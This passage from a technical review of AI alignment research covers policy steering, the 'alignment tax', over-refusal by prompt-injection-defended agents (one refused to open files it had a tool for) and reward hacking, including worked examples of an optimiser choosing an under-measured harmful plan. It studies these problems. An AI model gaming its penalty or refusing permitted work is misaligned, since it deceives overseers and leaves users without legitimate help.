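Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much of the improvement came from steering. They ran the same agents with the signs reversed, so that the alignment policy favoured violations. At α = 0.2, the total fell from 162 to 108, compared with 106 when they steered away from violations. Points fell to about 19 in both cases. Nearly all of the drop at that setting therefore came from something other than the direction of steering. A plausible cause is the conversion from reward estimates to probabilities, which can make an agent choose less decisively and so achieve less of everything, including harm. Testing the converted policy at α = 0 would separate the two effects. The direction clearly matters at higher α. With α = 0.8, deception was 71 when the researchers steered against it and 159 when they steered towards it.

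Reversed steering also undid earlier training. At α = 0.8, it raised deception from 98 to 162 in the agents with an artificial conscience, more than the unsteered agents showed. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as flexibility, which is useful if the agent was originally trained toward the wrong target. But it also lets anyone who can replace the alignment policy remove the agent's good conduct without retraining it.

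The classifiers missed few violations but raised many false alarms. The reported figures imply that only about one in nine of the actions flagged as killing actually was one. The researchers accept this because a false alarm only makes the agent more cautious, though that caution can lower its score. Targeting one violation can also encourage another. Deception is often the milder alternative to violence in the games, and agents that killed less tended to deceive more.

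### Defending a computer network

The cyber-defence study by Mujtaba and colleagues shows the trade-off in more detail, using networks of 16, 31, 46 or 61 machines. The defending agent loses reward when an attacker compromises ordinary machines or disrupts service, and when the agent itself takes a machine offline to restore it. The best possible reward is zero. This reward neglects the servers that matter for confidentiality, integrity or availability. There are three of these in the smallest network and twelve in the largest.

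To build the alignment policy, the researchers score each action by how much it protects the chosen quality and calculate how far that score is from the best attainable one. A softmax over the negative distances makes the closest actions the most probable. The researchers trained five agents from different random seeds for each experiment. The table shows results for confidentiality against an attacker that targets the neglected servers. "Aligned" is the share of steps on which the agent chose an action that the researchers class as aligned. "Damage" is a separate measure of successful attacks on those servers. The adaptive agent changes α by a rule during the attack.

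| Agent | Aligned, 16 machines | Damage | Reward | Aligned, 61 machines | Damage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.00 | 0.61 | −588 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −991 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −4,560 |
| α = 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.27 | −3,648 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −16,992 |
| Training bonus, λ = 3 | 0.90 | 0.27 | −723 | 0.06 | 0.35 | −4,028 |
| Adaptive α | 0.52 | 0.28 | −970 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −4,332 |

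Reward falls faster and faster as α rises. On the smallest network, it drops by about 400 points as α goes from 0 to 0.5 and by another 2,650 as α goes from 0.5 to 1. At α = 1, the agent does worse on its task than an agent that only watches the network, which scores −3,199. In the text games, by contrast, more than half the total loss of points occurred before α reached 0.2. A designer therefore can't assume that a little guidance will reduce reward only slightly.

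The researchers look for a knee-point, the value of α beyond which reward drops steeply for each further gain in alignment. They place it at about 0.75 to 0.79 against an attacker that targets the neglected servers, and 0.65 to 0.77 against one that ignores them. But in their discussion they report higher values for the attacker that ignores the servers, so it is unclear how the attacker affects the best α.

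A bigger problem is that the alignment score appears to rest on the same judgement of actions as the steering policy. The unguided agent never chooses an aligned action and the alignment policy always does, so a mix must score about α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α, whatever happens to the servers. This explains why the score rises in a nearly straight line with α and barely changes with the size of the network, which the researchers offer as signs of robustness. It also means that the score can't reveal gaming. If the scoring rule wrongly gave credit for restoring a server that nobody had attacked, the alignment policy would keep restoring it and every restoration would count as a success.

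Damage is a better test because it measures what the attacker achieved. By that measure, an equal mix gave nearly all the available protection for confidentiality. Doubling α from 0.5 to 1 doubled the alignment score but reduced damage only from 0.29 to 0.27. A designer who set α at the reported knee-point would get a higher alignment score but very little extra safety.

Alignment scores also did not reliably predict damage when agents were trained with a bonus instead of steered. Averaged over the three qualities, agents trained with a bonus of λ = 3 had an alignment score of 0.91 on the smallest network and only 0.09 on the largest. The researchers suspect that, with so many machines and actions, the agent receives the bonus too rarely to learn from it. For availability, damage on the largest network was as high as with no guidance. But for confidentiality, an agent with an alignment score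 of only 0.06 held damage to 0.35. Full steering held it to 0.31 but lost four times as much reward. On the smallest network, the training bonus was the better method. It matched the protection of full steering with a fifth of the loss in total reward, and it did even better against a more direct attacker that the agent had not met in training.

The adaptive rule sets α to 1 when it detects a compromised server of the relevant kind and to 0 otherwise. Mujtaba and colleagues report an alignment score of about 0.52, compared with 0.51 for a fixed α of 0.5. This small gain is doubtful, because in their detailed results for the smallest network, the fixed α does as well or slightly better against the same attacker. The adaptive rule has advantages in other results. Against an attacker that ignored the neglected servers, the adaptive agent aligned to confidentiality scored −731, almost the same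 as with no guidance, while the agent with the fixed α scored −804. Against the more direct attacker, the adaptive rule cut damage to 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the fixed α.

However, the rule reacts only after harm has begun. If the attacker compromises a server at one step, the defender detects it at the next and follows the unguided policy until then. A short delay may be tolerable if restarting a service fixes the problem, but it is less so for confidentiality, since restoring a server doesn't recover data that somebody has already copied. The researchers suggest raising α on early signs of an attack, which would reduce the delay but make the agent depend on a prediction as well as a detector.

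### When stronger guidance does more harm

Guidance can also steer an agent toward the wrong actions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, for language-model agents that work inside a harness, the software that divides a task into stages and gives the agent instructions for each one. They call a course of action recoverable if the agent can still complete the task correctly afterwards. Guidance multiplies the probability of each course of action by a weight and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

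The rescaling cancels when one compares recoverable courses with the rest, so

odds after guidance = odds before × (average weight on recoverable courses / average weight on the others)

The retention gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the average weight guidance gives recoverable courses to the average weight it gives the others. Guidance helps if the gap is positive and harms if it is negative. Suppose the agent would stay on a recoverable course 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5. Giving recoverable courses twice the average weight of the others raises the odds to 3, or 75%, while giving them half the average weight lowers the odds to 0.75, or 43%.

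Wang and colleagues add that stronger guidance enlarges the gap but can't change its sign. On this view, strengthening misdirected guidance only makes it more harmful. The claim holds in simple cases, such as when all recoverable courses get one rating and all the others get another. It also holds for a single step under a mixed policy, because the chance of a good action changes linearly with α. But the claim is not true in general, and their formal proof covers only the sign test at a given strength.

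Even when only a few ratings are wrong, guidance that helps when mild can do harm when strong. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of staying recoverable without guidance, and guidance of strength λ weights each course of action by e^(λg), where g is its rating. Every recoverable course has a rating of 1. Of the others, 90% have a rating of 0 and 10% mistakenly have a rating of 2. At λ = 1, the average weight is 2.7 for recoverable courses and 1.6 for the others, so the chance of staying recoverable rises to 71%. At λ = 3, the average weights are 20 and 41, and the chance falls to 42%. Strong guidance concentrates on the highest ratings, which here are the mistaken ones, just as a policy under weak KL control concentrates on a reward model's errors. A designer who finds that mild guidance helps therefore still has to test stronger guidance before using it.

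In their experiment with misdirected guidance, the researchers asked a language model to analyse charts from incomplete text data, without seeing the picture. They added up to ten rules to the prompt, and another model judged whether each answer made unsupported claims. With general rules about how to analyse a chart, the share of answers with unsupported claims rose from 0.20 to nearly 0.90 as the number of rules grew. The model could satisfy these rules only by describing details it couldn't see, although nobody wrote them to mislead. With rules to respect the limits of the data, the share stayed near 0.35. These results support the warning about misdirected guidance, but not the prediction that well-directed guidance becomes more helpful as it is strengthened. The test was small, with 18 answers for each combination of rule type and number of rules.

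Wang and colleagues also consider how much of a task to guide. A guided stage can still fail, so guiding another stage is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds. Suppose a task has three stages and each guided stage succeeds 95% of the time. Without guidance, the agent has a 75% chance of finishing all three stages, a 90% chance of finishing the last two and a 97% chance of finishing the last one. Guiding the first two stages gives an 87.5% chance of success, compared with 75% for no guidance and 85.7% for guiding all three. There is little evidence from real agents. In the one case study, on a scheduling problem, the agent succeeded with guidance for the first three steps but got stuck in repeated revisions when given the full plan.

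### A separate value module for language models

Mixing policies is simple when an agent has a short list of actions to score. It is harder for a language model, because the model builds an answer from many small choices and whether a word is harmful may depend on the whole conversation. In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) address this by training a separate module that guides the model without changing its parameters.

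The module works in a loop as the model writes. It reads the model's internal activations and compresses them into a few hundred numbers that represent the state of the answer. A discriminator scores how safe that state is, and the module calculates which small change to the state would raise the score fastest. It then converts that change into five to ten artificial tokens, placed after the user's prompt, which the model processes like ordinary text. The module updates these tokens gradually because abrupt changes made the guidance unstable and fixed tokens couldn't adapt to the developing answer.

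Chen and colleagues first train the discriminator to recognise harmful text, both alone and in context. They then freeze it and train the component that produces the artificial tokens, rewarding low predicted risk along with fluent, appropriate answers. Their method has no α to guarantee the module a share of control. It also puts the discriminator under optimisation pressure that the text-game classifiers never faced, since training can find answers that the discriminator wrongly rates as safe.

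One of the paper's two main safety measures, the "harmful score", would not detect that failure because it is the discriminator's own estimate. It fell by 72% to 89% on one dataset and 45% to 74% on another. The results on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, are more informative. Across four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, the share of successful attacks fell from 67–77% to 14–19%. With a standard method that retrains the model on preferred answers, the share was 25–36%. So the module does more than lower its own discriminator's estimate of harm, at least on requests of this kind.

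The module also makes the model refuse much more often, in 76% to 92% of HarmBench cases. Refusal is the right response to a harmful request, but the main results measure the effect on ordinary use by fluency, which a fluent refusal of a harmless request would not lower. Running the module increases response time by 52% to 65%. The module is also not fully independent of the model it guides, because it relies on that model's activations. If a harmful request produces activations that resemble those of a harmless one, the module may not correct them.

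## What guidance costs in performance

Suppose a sales agent talks to 100 customers. Without guidance, it makes 70 sales, 10 of them by lying to people who would not otherwise have bought. The designer adds a penalty for lying and retrains the agent, which now never lies but makes only 40 sales. The 30 lost sales are its alignment tax, the performance it loses because the designer added an alignment requirement.

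Ten of those sales were possible only by lying. They were lost to a real conflict, where the best-scoring act is harmful. Suppose the agent loses eight more because the penalty also applies when it truthfully calls a product a bestseller, so it stops using the word. These sales are lost to false alarms, where the term penalises harmless acts. The last twelve are lost to poor training. While learning not to lie, the agent also stopped mentioning discounts, although mentioning them is honest, sells products and never triggers the penalty.

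On a graph of sales against lies, the Pareto frontier runs from 70 sales with ten lies to 60 sales with none. The real conflict is the slope of this line, the number of sales given up for each lie avoided, which a Lagrange multiplier measures. An agent that also loses sales to false alarms makes 52 sales with no lies, so it is below the frontier. But if the designer plots sales against the measured penalty instead of actual lies, this agent appears to be on the frontier, because winning back any of the eight sales would raise the penalty. The poorly trained agent, with 40 sales, is below the frontier on both graphs. *SAHOO* (2026) calls points inside the frontier "dominated", meaning that another policy sells more without lying more.

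A requirement lowers the best achievable performance only if none of the best-scoring policies already meets it. It can't raise that performance, because it only shrinks the set of policies the designer may choose from. But training rarely finds the best policy, so a measured tax can be negative. If the unguided agent learned badly, it might make only 55 sales, while a guided agent might make 58 honestly because the penalty happened to teach it to describe products more clearly. The tax would then be −3, even though the best honest agent would still sell less than the best dishonest one. The SafeLife agents that earned more reward with a side-effect penalty than without one may be an example.

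### The tax on language models

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021. Lin and colleagues later examined it more broadly. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, but a small loss remained.

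*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition:

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is a score on general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model afterwards. This single number doesn't reveal which kind of loss produced it.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety training lowers the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They started with s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on worked reasoning. They trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, going through the set five times. In one version, DirectRefusal, every response was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other version used SafeChain, an existing dataset with long chains of thought. The table gives average accuracy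 on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that drew an answer which a moderation model judged harmful.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The model lost about half a point of accuracy for each point of harm that DirectRefusal removed, compared with about a quarter of a point for SafeChain.

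None of this loss can come from real conflict, because the right answer to a mathematics problem doesn't harm anyone. Poor training is a likely cause for DirectRefusal, since a thousand examples of the same short thought could teach a model to stop thinking early. The model may also have refused some of the test questions. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often it refused harmless questions, so we can't tell the two causes apart using their results.

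Their results for other models also suggest poor training. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on a science test by only 1 point while cutting its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suspect that accuracy fell so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the examples resembled what this model would have written. On a third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the same test by 8 points and slightly raised harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

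The measure of harm also produces false alarms. One of the harmful test questions asks what "the f word" is in Spanish, and the moderation model classed a correct answer as hate speech and offensive language. Training a model to refuse such questions would improve its safety score but make it less useful to language learners.

### The tax on agents that use tools

An agent that works in many steps can lose more than a chatbot, since one mistaken refusal may stop the whole task. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, file or email the agent reads. StruQ and SecAlign are two methods for this training, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's later version of SecAlign. The agents attempted 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, in up to ten steps each.

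| Model and defence | Refused at first step | Malformed first step | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1, Meta SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, none | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

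At the first step, the agent has seen only its instructions and a harmless task, so there is no attack to resist. The two older defences still fail there, in different ways. SecAlign causes false alarms. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the SecAlign version of Llama replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for doing so. The software prompted it to try again, but it kept refusing until it ran out of steps. StruQ fails mostly because poor training damaged the agent's ability to write valid commands.

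The last column probably understates the loss in performance, because it counts every task that the agent ended before the step limit, whether or not the result was right. StruQ's small loss on Llama may therefore hide tasks that the agent finished badly. But the researchers also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, so agents sensitive to such phrases would probably do better in ordinary use. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Results ranged from almost no loss to almost total failure, which shows that the training recipe matters a great deal.

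Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to train an agent for both task completion and safety. The agent operates a computer through its mouse and keyboard. They added hazards such as phishing pages to ordinary tasks, making sure each task still had a safe solution. The agent first learned to imitate examples of ordinary work, work that continued safely past a hazard, and refusals of harmful requests. It then completed 49.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop work, and avoided 66.3% of attacks in a separate safety test. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks raised completion to 54.2% but lowered avoidance to 64.3%.

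The researchers compared the two kinds of safety example and found that refusals accounted for most of the protection. Examples of safe continuation preserved more task success at a similar level of protection, which suggests that part of the usual performance loss comes from teaching agents only how to stop. *AgentBoundary* (2026) applies a similar idea to an already trained agent. A second model rewrites the agent's next thought, both to steer it away from forbidden actions and to get it working again after a mistaken refusal.

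### A city simulation

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied the trade-off among agents that try to mislead each other. In a simplified New York, 150 Blue agents try to reach assigned destinations without passing certain billboards, while 100 Red agents try to talk them into passing the billboards, which earns advertising revenue. No agent knows which side another is on. All start as the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. After each round, the researchers label behaviour as desirable or undesirable, add examples written by a larger model, and train both sides.

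| Round | Blue agents that arrived | Passed a billboard | Arrived without passing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.0% | 76.0% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 42.0% | 82.0% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 55.3% | 78.7% | 16.0% |
| 8 | 44.7% | 70.7% | 24.0% |
| 10 | 57.3% | 76.0% | 18.0% |

Task success rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, but unevenly. Round 10 had the most arrivals, 17 more than the untrained agents, but was no safer than they were. Agents that had passed a billboard on the way accounted for 16 of that increase. Round 8 was the safest, but slightly fewer of its agents arrived than before training.

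Sinha and colleagues describe this as a persistent trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Of the ten sets of results, only rounds 8 and 10 are on the frontier. Round 8 had 19 fewer arrivals than round 10 and 8 fewer agents that passed a billboard, so a designer should prefer it only if passing a billboard is at least 2.4 times as bad as arriving is good. But one of these two rounds dominates each of the other sets, including the untrained agents. Most of the variation between rounds therefore comes from better or worse policies, with no safety gained in exchange for the lost performance.

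The difference between the safest round and the most successful round is also weak evidence of a real conflict between the two goals. With 150 agents in a round, chance alone could easily explain a fall in billboard visits from 76.0% to 70.7%. The Red agents were also learning, so the Blue agents in rounds 8 and 10 faced different opponents. Some agents in every round arrived without passing a billboard, so the goals were at least sometimes compatible.

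### The interference matrix

Shukla and Joshi (2025) proposed directly measuring how pursuing one goal affects another. They developed the method in *A Stochastic Differential Equation Framework for Multi-Objective LLM Interactions*, using 400 sessions in which a language model repeatedly revised computer code. Joshi and Shukla later applied it to AI agents more generally in *Governance- and Security-by-Design*.

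Let x be a list of scores for the code's security, efficiency and functionality, each measured relative to the level at which it would settle. Near that level, the model is

dx = Ax dt + Σ dW

where A is a matrix of constants, t is time and Σ dW is random noise. The entry A_ij is the rate at which goal i changes for each unit by which goal j is above its settled level. The interference matrix keeps the entries that link different goals and sets the diagonal, which describes each goal's effect on itself, to zero. For code generation, the paper gives these values:

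| Goal affected | Effect of security | Effect of efficiency | Effect of functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Functionality | −0.09 | −0.17 | 0 |

Each extra unit of functionality lowers security at a rate of 0.09 and efficiency at a rate of 0.17. Joshi and Shukla also state that improving efficiency degrades security, but the matrix entry for that effect is zero.

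The matrix shows where goals interfere but not how large the eventual loss is, because that also depends on the diagonal entries left out of it. Suppose functionality stays one unit above its settled level. If security recovers at a rate of 0.5 per unit of shortfall, it settles 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 units lower. With the same interference but a recovery rate of 0.05, it settles 1.8 units lower.

The entries also depend on the strategy the model is instructed to follow, such as favouring new features or balancing all three goals. A negative entry therefore shows that goals conflict under that strategy, and the conflict might be real or might result from poor training. The linear model applies only near the settled level, as the paper acknowledges, and strong optimisation is likely to push a system far from that level.

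### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Some researchers regard the tax as inevitable, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* includes that word in its definition. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support from engineering, pointing out that even a simple control system loses average performance when engineers make it robust to the worst disturbances. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive theoretical limits on how well fine-tuning can serve both safety and capability. They study how training for capability erodes safety and how the result depends on the similarity of the training data, so their theory is more about one way of building a model than about the goals themselves. Huang and colleagues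 call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but only for developers who train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

The case that poor training causes the performance loss is stronger, because changes in method often reduce the loss. One such method compares the direction in which safety training would move the model's parameters with the direction that would improve its general ability. Suppose a model has two parameters, safety improves fastest in the direction (2, −1), and general ability improves in the direction (0, 1). A step of (2, −1) would damage general ability. The method removes the conflicting part, leaving (2, 0), which avoids that damage and keeps four-fifths of the safety improvement. This works only for small steps, since the directions change as the parameters change.

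*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) finds that the conflict between safety and utility is concentrated in some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. When safety training changed the heads with the most conflict, a Mistral model scored 27.8% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the conflicting part of each training step raised the score to 51.4%. Training the heads with little conflict instead, using the same correction, gave a score of 53.5%. Because the loss in performance changes this much with the choice of heads, it can't be inherent in the goal of safety.

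Other methods reportedly cause little or no loss in performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds examples of well-behaved AI to a model's initial training text and finds only a marginal effect on general ability. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) trains models that handle images and text to check a request in structured steps. Adding a reward for the quality of those steps to its basic one raised safety from 82.3 to 84.1 but lowered helpfulness from 62.7 to 58.9. Adding a further reward for sufficiently deep reasoning brought safety to 84.4 and helpfulness to 71.1. These scores measure answers to safety-related requests, so a model could improve on them while getting worse at mathematics.

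A safety method that works for one model may not work for another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning for a new task. SafeLoRA made two Llama models safer but less accurate, but on one science dataset it made a Qwen model less safe and less accurate.

False alarms can be harder to remove than poor training. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an agent can't learn to act safely from inputs that leave out what the user intends and has authorised. If an agent receives 100 identical requests to delete an account, 90 of them from the owner, and sees only the requests, it must refuse 90 legitimate users, delete ten accounts without permission, or make some of both errors. On those inputs, the loss is as unavoidable as one caused by real conflict, but it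 disappears if the designer gives the agent a way to check who is asking.

Most of the tax that researchers have measured looks avoidable, but this is partly because they usually measure it on mathematics, science and office tasks, where success rarely requires harm. It is almost impossible to detect a real conflict between safety and performance with such tests, because that conflict arises in settings like the persuasion game, where the task itself rewards some of the misconduct. Finding no tax on mathematics is therefore little reason to expect none on persuasion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reasonably concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

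### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison should change only the guidance. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, came close by comparing safety-trained models with versions that other people had modified to refuse less. Each pair had the same tasks, tools, software, time limits and random seeds. Two safety-trained Gemma models did worse than their modified versions on authorised security work. It isn't clear that over-caution was the cause, because the larger Gemma model never refused and the same gap appeared on ordinary coding tasks. A safety-trained Qwen model did better than its modified version, and a modified Llama model couldn't use the tools properly. The modifications had evidently changed more than the models' willingness to refuse, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of safety training.

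Other comparisons change more than one thing at once. The 1-point loss that Li and Zhao report for Meta SecAlign compares a defended Llama 3.1 with an undefended Llama 3, so it mixes the effect of the defence with the difference between the two models. In Huang and colleagues' study, DirectRefusal combines refusals with short thoughts. A useful control would be to train s1.1 on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts. If its reasoning fell as far as it did with DirectRefusal, the short thoughts would explain the loss rather than the refusals.

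Researchers should also compare methods at the same level of safety, or show each method's full trade-off between safety and performance. Otherwise a method can appear to preserve performance well just because it does very little to improve safety. In simulations with adversaries, researchers should test the Blue agents from every round against the same fixed set of Red agents.

Any comparison must also count over-refusal (refusing harmless requests or useful advice), because an agent that refuses everything does no harm. Likewise, an agent too incompetent to finish any task would avoid every attack in the safety test that Kang and colleagues used. In the city simulation, untrained Blue agents rejected 93% of the Red agents' suggestions to visit a billboard, but they also rejected 88% of the safe suggestions from other Blue agents, so they were ignoring almost everyone. By round 10 they rejected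 84% of the safe suggestions and still 93% of the harmful ones, so they had become slightly better at telling the two apart.

Researchers need to measure an agent's over-refusal across whole tasks. Li and Zhao note that the false-alarm rates reported for prompt injection defences are typically below 5% on harmless inputs. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing at each step, and any refusal ended the task, it would finish only 36% of harmless 20-step tasks.

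## How an optimiser games a guidance term

In the two-plan example, the penalty has so far measured harm correctly. Plan A earns 6 and does no harm, while plan B earns 10 and does 5 units of harm. Now suppose the agent finds two more plans whose harm the penalty measures incorrectly. Plan C (not the plan C used earlier to illustrate a non-convex frontier) earns 9 and does 8 units of harm, but the penalty records only 0.5. Plan D earns 8 and does no harm, but a false alarm gives it a penalty of 1. For a sales agent, B might be lying in emails that an auditor reads, C telling worse lies on an unrecorded phone line, and D truthfully calling a product a bestseller.

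If one unit of harm cancels one unit of reward, a plan's true value is its reward minus its harm.

| Plan | Reward | Measured penalty | True harm | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 − 5λ | 5 |
| C | 9 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 − 0.5λ | 1 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 − λ | 8 |

Plan B has the highest score when the weight λ is below 2/9, or about 0.22. Plan C scores highest from there up to λ = 6, and plan A scores highest above that. As the designer raises λ from zero, the true value of the chosen plan goes from 5 to 1 and then to 6. Plan D is the best of the four but is never chosen, because C has both a higher reward and a lower measured penalty.

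A moderate penalty can therefore be worse than none, and the designer would not see this in their own figures. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 cuts the measured penalty by 90% and the reward by only 10%, while actual harm rises from 5 to 8. This depends on C being worse than B. If C did only 3 units of harm, it would be worth 6, and the same penalty would be an improvement.

The penalty looks sound until the search finds C. Among A, B and D, the correlation between measured penalty and true harm is 0.98, and any λ between 0.5 and 2 makes the agent choose D, the best plan. A designer who tests the term on a weak agent that never finds C could reasonably settle on λ = 1. Including C lowers the correlation to 0.29, and a stronger agent with the same objective would find C and choose it, although it is the worst plan.

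Changing the weight can't fix this. A weight above 6 rules out C, but the agent then chooses A, which is worth 2 less than D. Even so, a high weight rules out C only because the penalty records a little of C's harm. If it recorded none, C would beat A at every weight, pass any hard limit, and win under strict priority for conduct. Correcting the measure does help, because if the penalty recorded C's full harm of 8, the agent would choose D at any weight between 0.5 and 2, even with the false alarm left in.

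### Scores that can't be gamed

A designer would like a guarantee that no plan like C exists. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a guarantee is possible. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, and J(π) its score, including any penalty. They call V and J hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π′) > J(π) and V(π′) < V(π)

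so that switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the true value. Switching from B to C at λ = 1 is an example.

With only plans A, B and D to choose from, V and J are not hackable at λ = 1, because the plans' scores (6, 5 and 7) and true values (6, 5 and 8) rank them in the same order. V and J become hackable if the agent may also choose between plans at random. Picking D 48% of the time and B otherwise gives an average score of 5.96 and an average true value of 6.44. Plan A has a score and a true value of 6, so switching from this mixture to A raises the score and lowers the true value.

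Skalse and colleagues prove that randomising almost always has this effect. If the agent can use any policy, including randomised ones, V and J are hackable unless one of them has the same value for every policy or the two rank all policies in exactly the same order. Their abstract mentions only the first exception, which makes the result sound slightly stronger than it is.

The proof represents each policy by its visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. The policy's total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function gives the direction in which total reward rises fastest. If two reward functions point in different directions, some move raises total reward under one and lowers it under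 the other. A set of policies that leaves room to move in every direction must contain such a move, but a short list of separate policies may not.

The problem remains even if we ignore policies that no sensible training would produce. Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if the agent considers only policies that score within some small distance of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones.

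For a guidance term, this means U − λP must rank every policy exactly as the true value does. Rescaling the whole score or adding a potential-based bonus preserves the ranking, but almost any other error puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theorem covers penalties that add up step by step, such as a count of broken objects, but not a KL penalty, which depends on the logarithms of the policy's own probabilities.

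The outlook is better if the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order, but rewarding only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful. Giving one point per room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the score wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

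They also prove that for any finite list of policies and any true reward, there is a useful proxy, neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, that never reverses the true order. To find one, they gradually alter the true reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. A proxy that treats the two as equal can't rank them wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the small correction that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. The theorem can fail without this condition. For example, every reward function puts an even mixture of two policies halfway between them, so a proxy can only copy the true order of the three, reverse it or treat them all as equal. A larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and a designer who can't measure V can't check whether a given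 penalty produces one.

The definition of hackability is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to switch between them. In the example with A, B and D, the score is hackable once the agent can randomise, yet D is still both the highest-scoring policy and the best one. The definition also counts policies with a low score and a high true value, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, though an agent training for a high score is unlikely to find them. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against gaming, but it does not show that gaming will happen.

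*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to only two policies, the one that is best under the current proxy and a reference policy. This comparison is closer to what a designer needs to know, which is whether optimising the score makes things worse. It does not protect against a loss relative to a third policy that would have been better still.

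Penalties that rely on predictions can also fail when the predictions are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents that plan with an inaccurate model of how the world responds to their actions. It proves that if the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, an inaccurate model will rank some pair of them in the wrong order, unless it preserves the whole ranking or ranks all policies equally. For finite sets of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't guarantee a safe inaccurate model. The paper does, however, derive a planning horizon within which the error stays below a chosen tolerance. The side-effect penalties that compare simulated futures depend on a world model, so an agent could lower them by finding plans whose side effects the model fails to predict.

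### Objectives that leave something out

Plan C escapes the penalty because part of its harm goes unmeasured. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad the result can be when an objective omits something people care about. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase together. The agent's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps increasing the objective's value for as long as it can.

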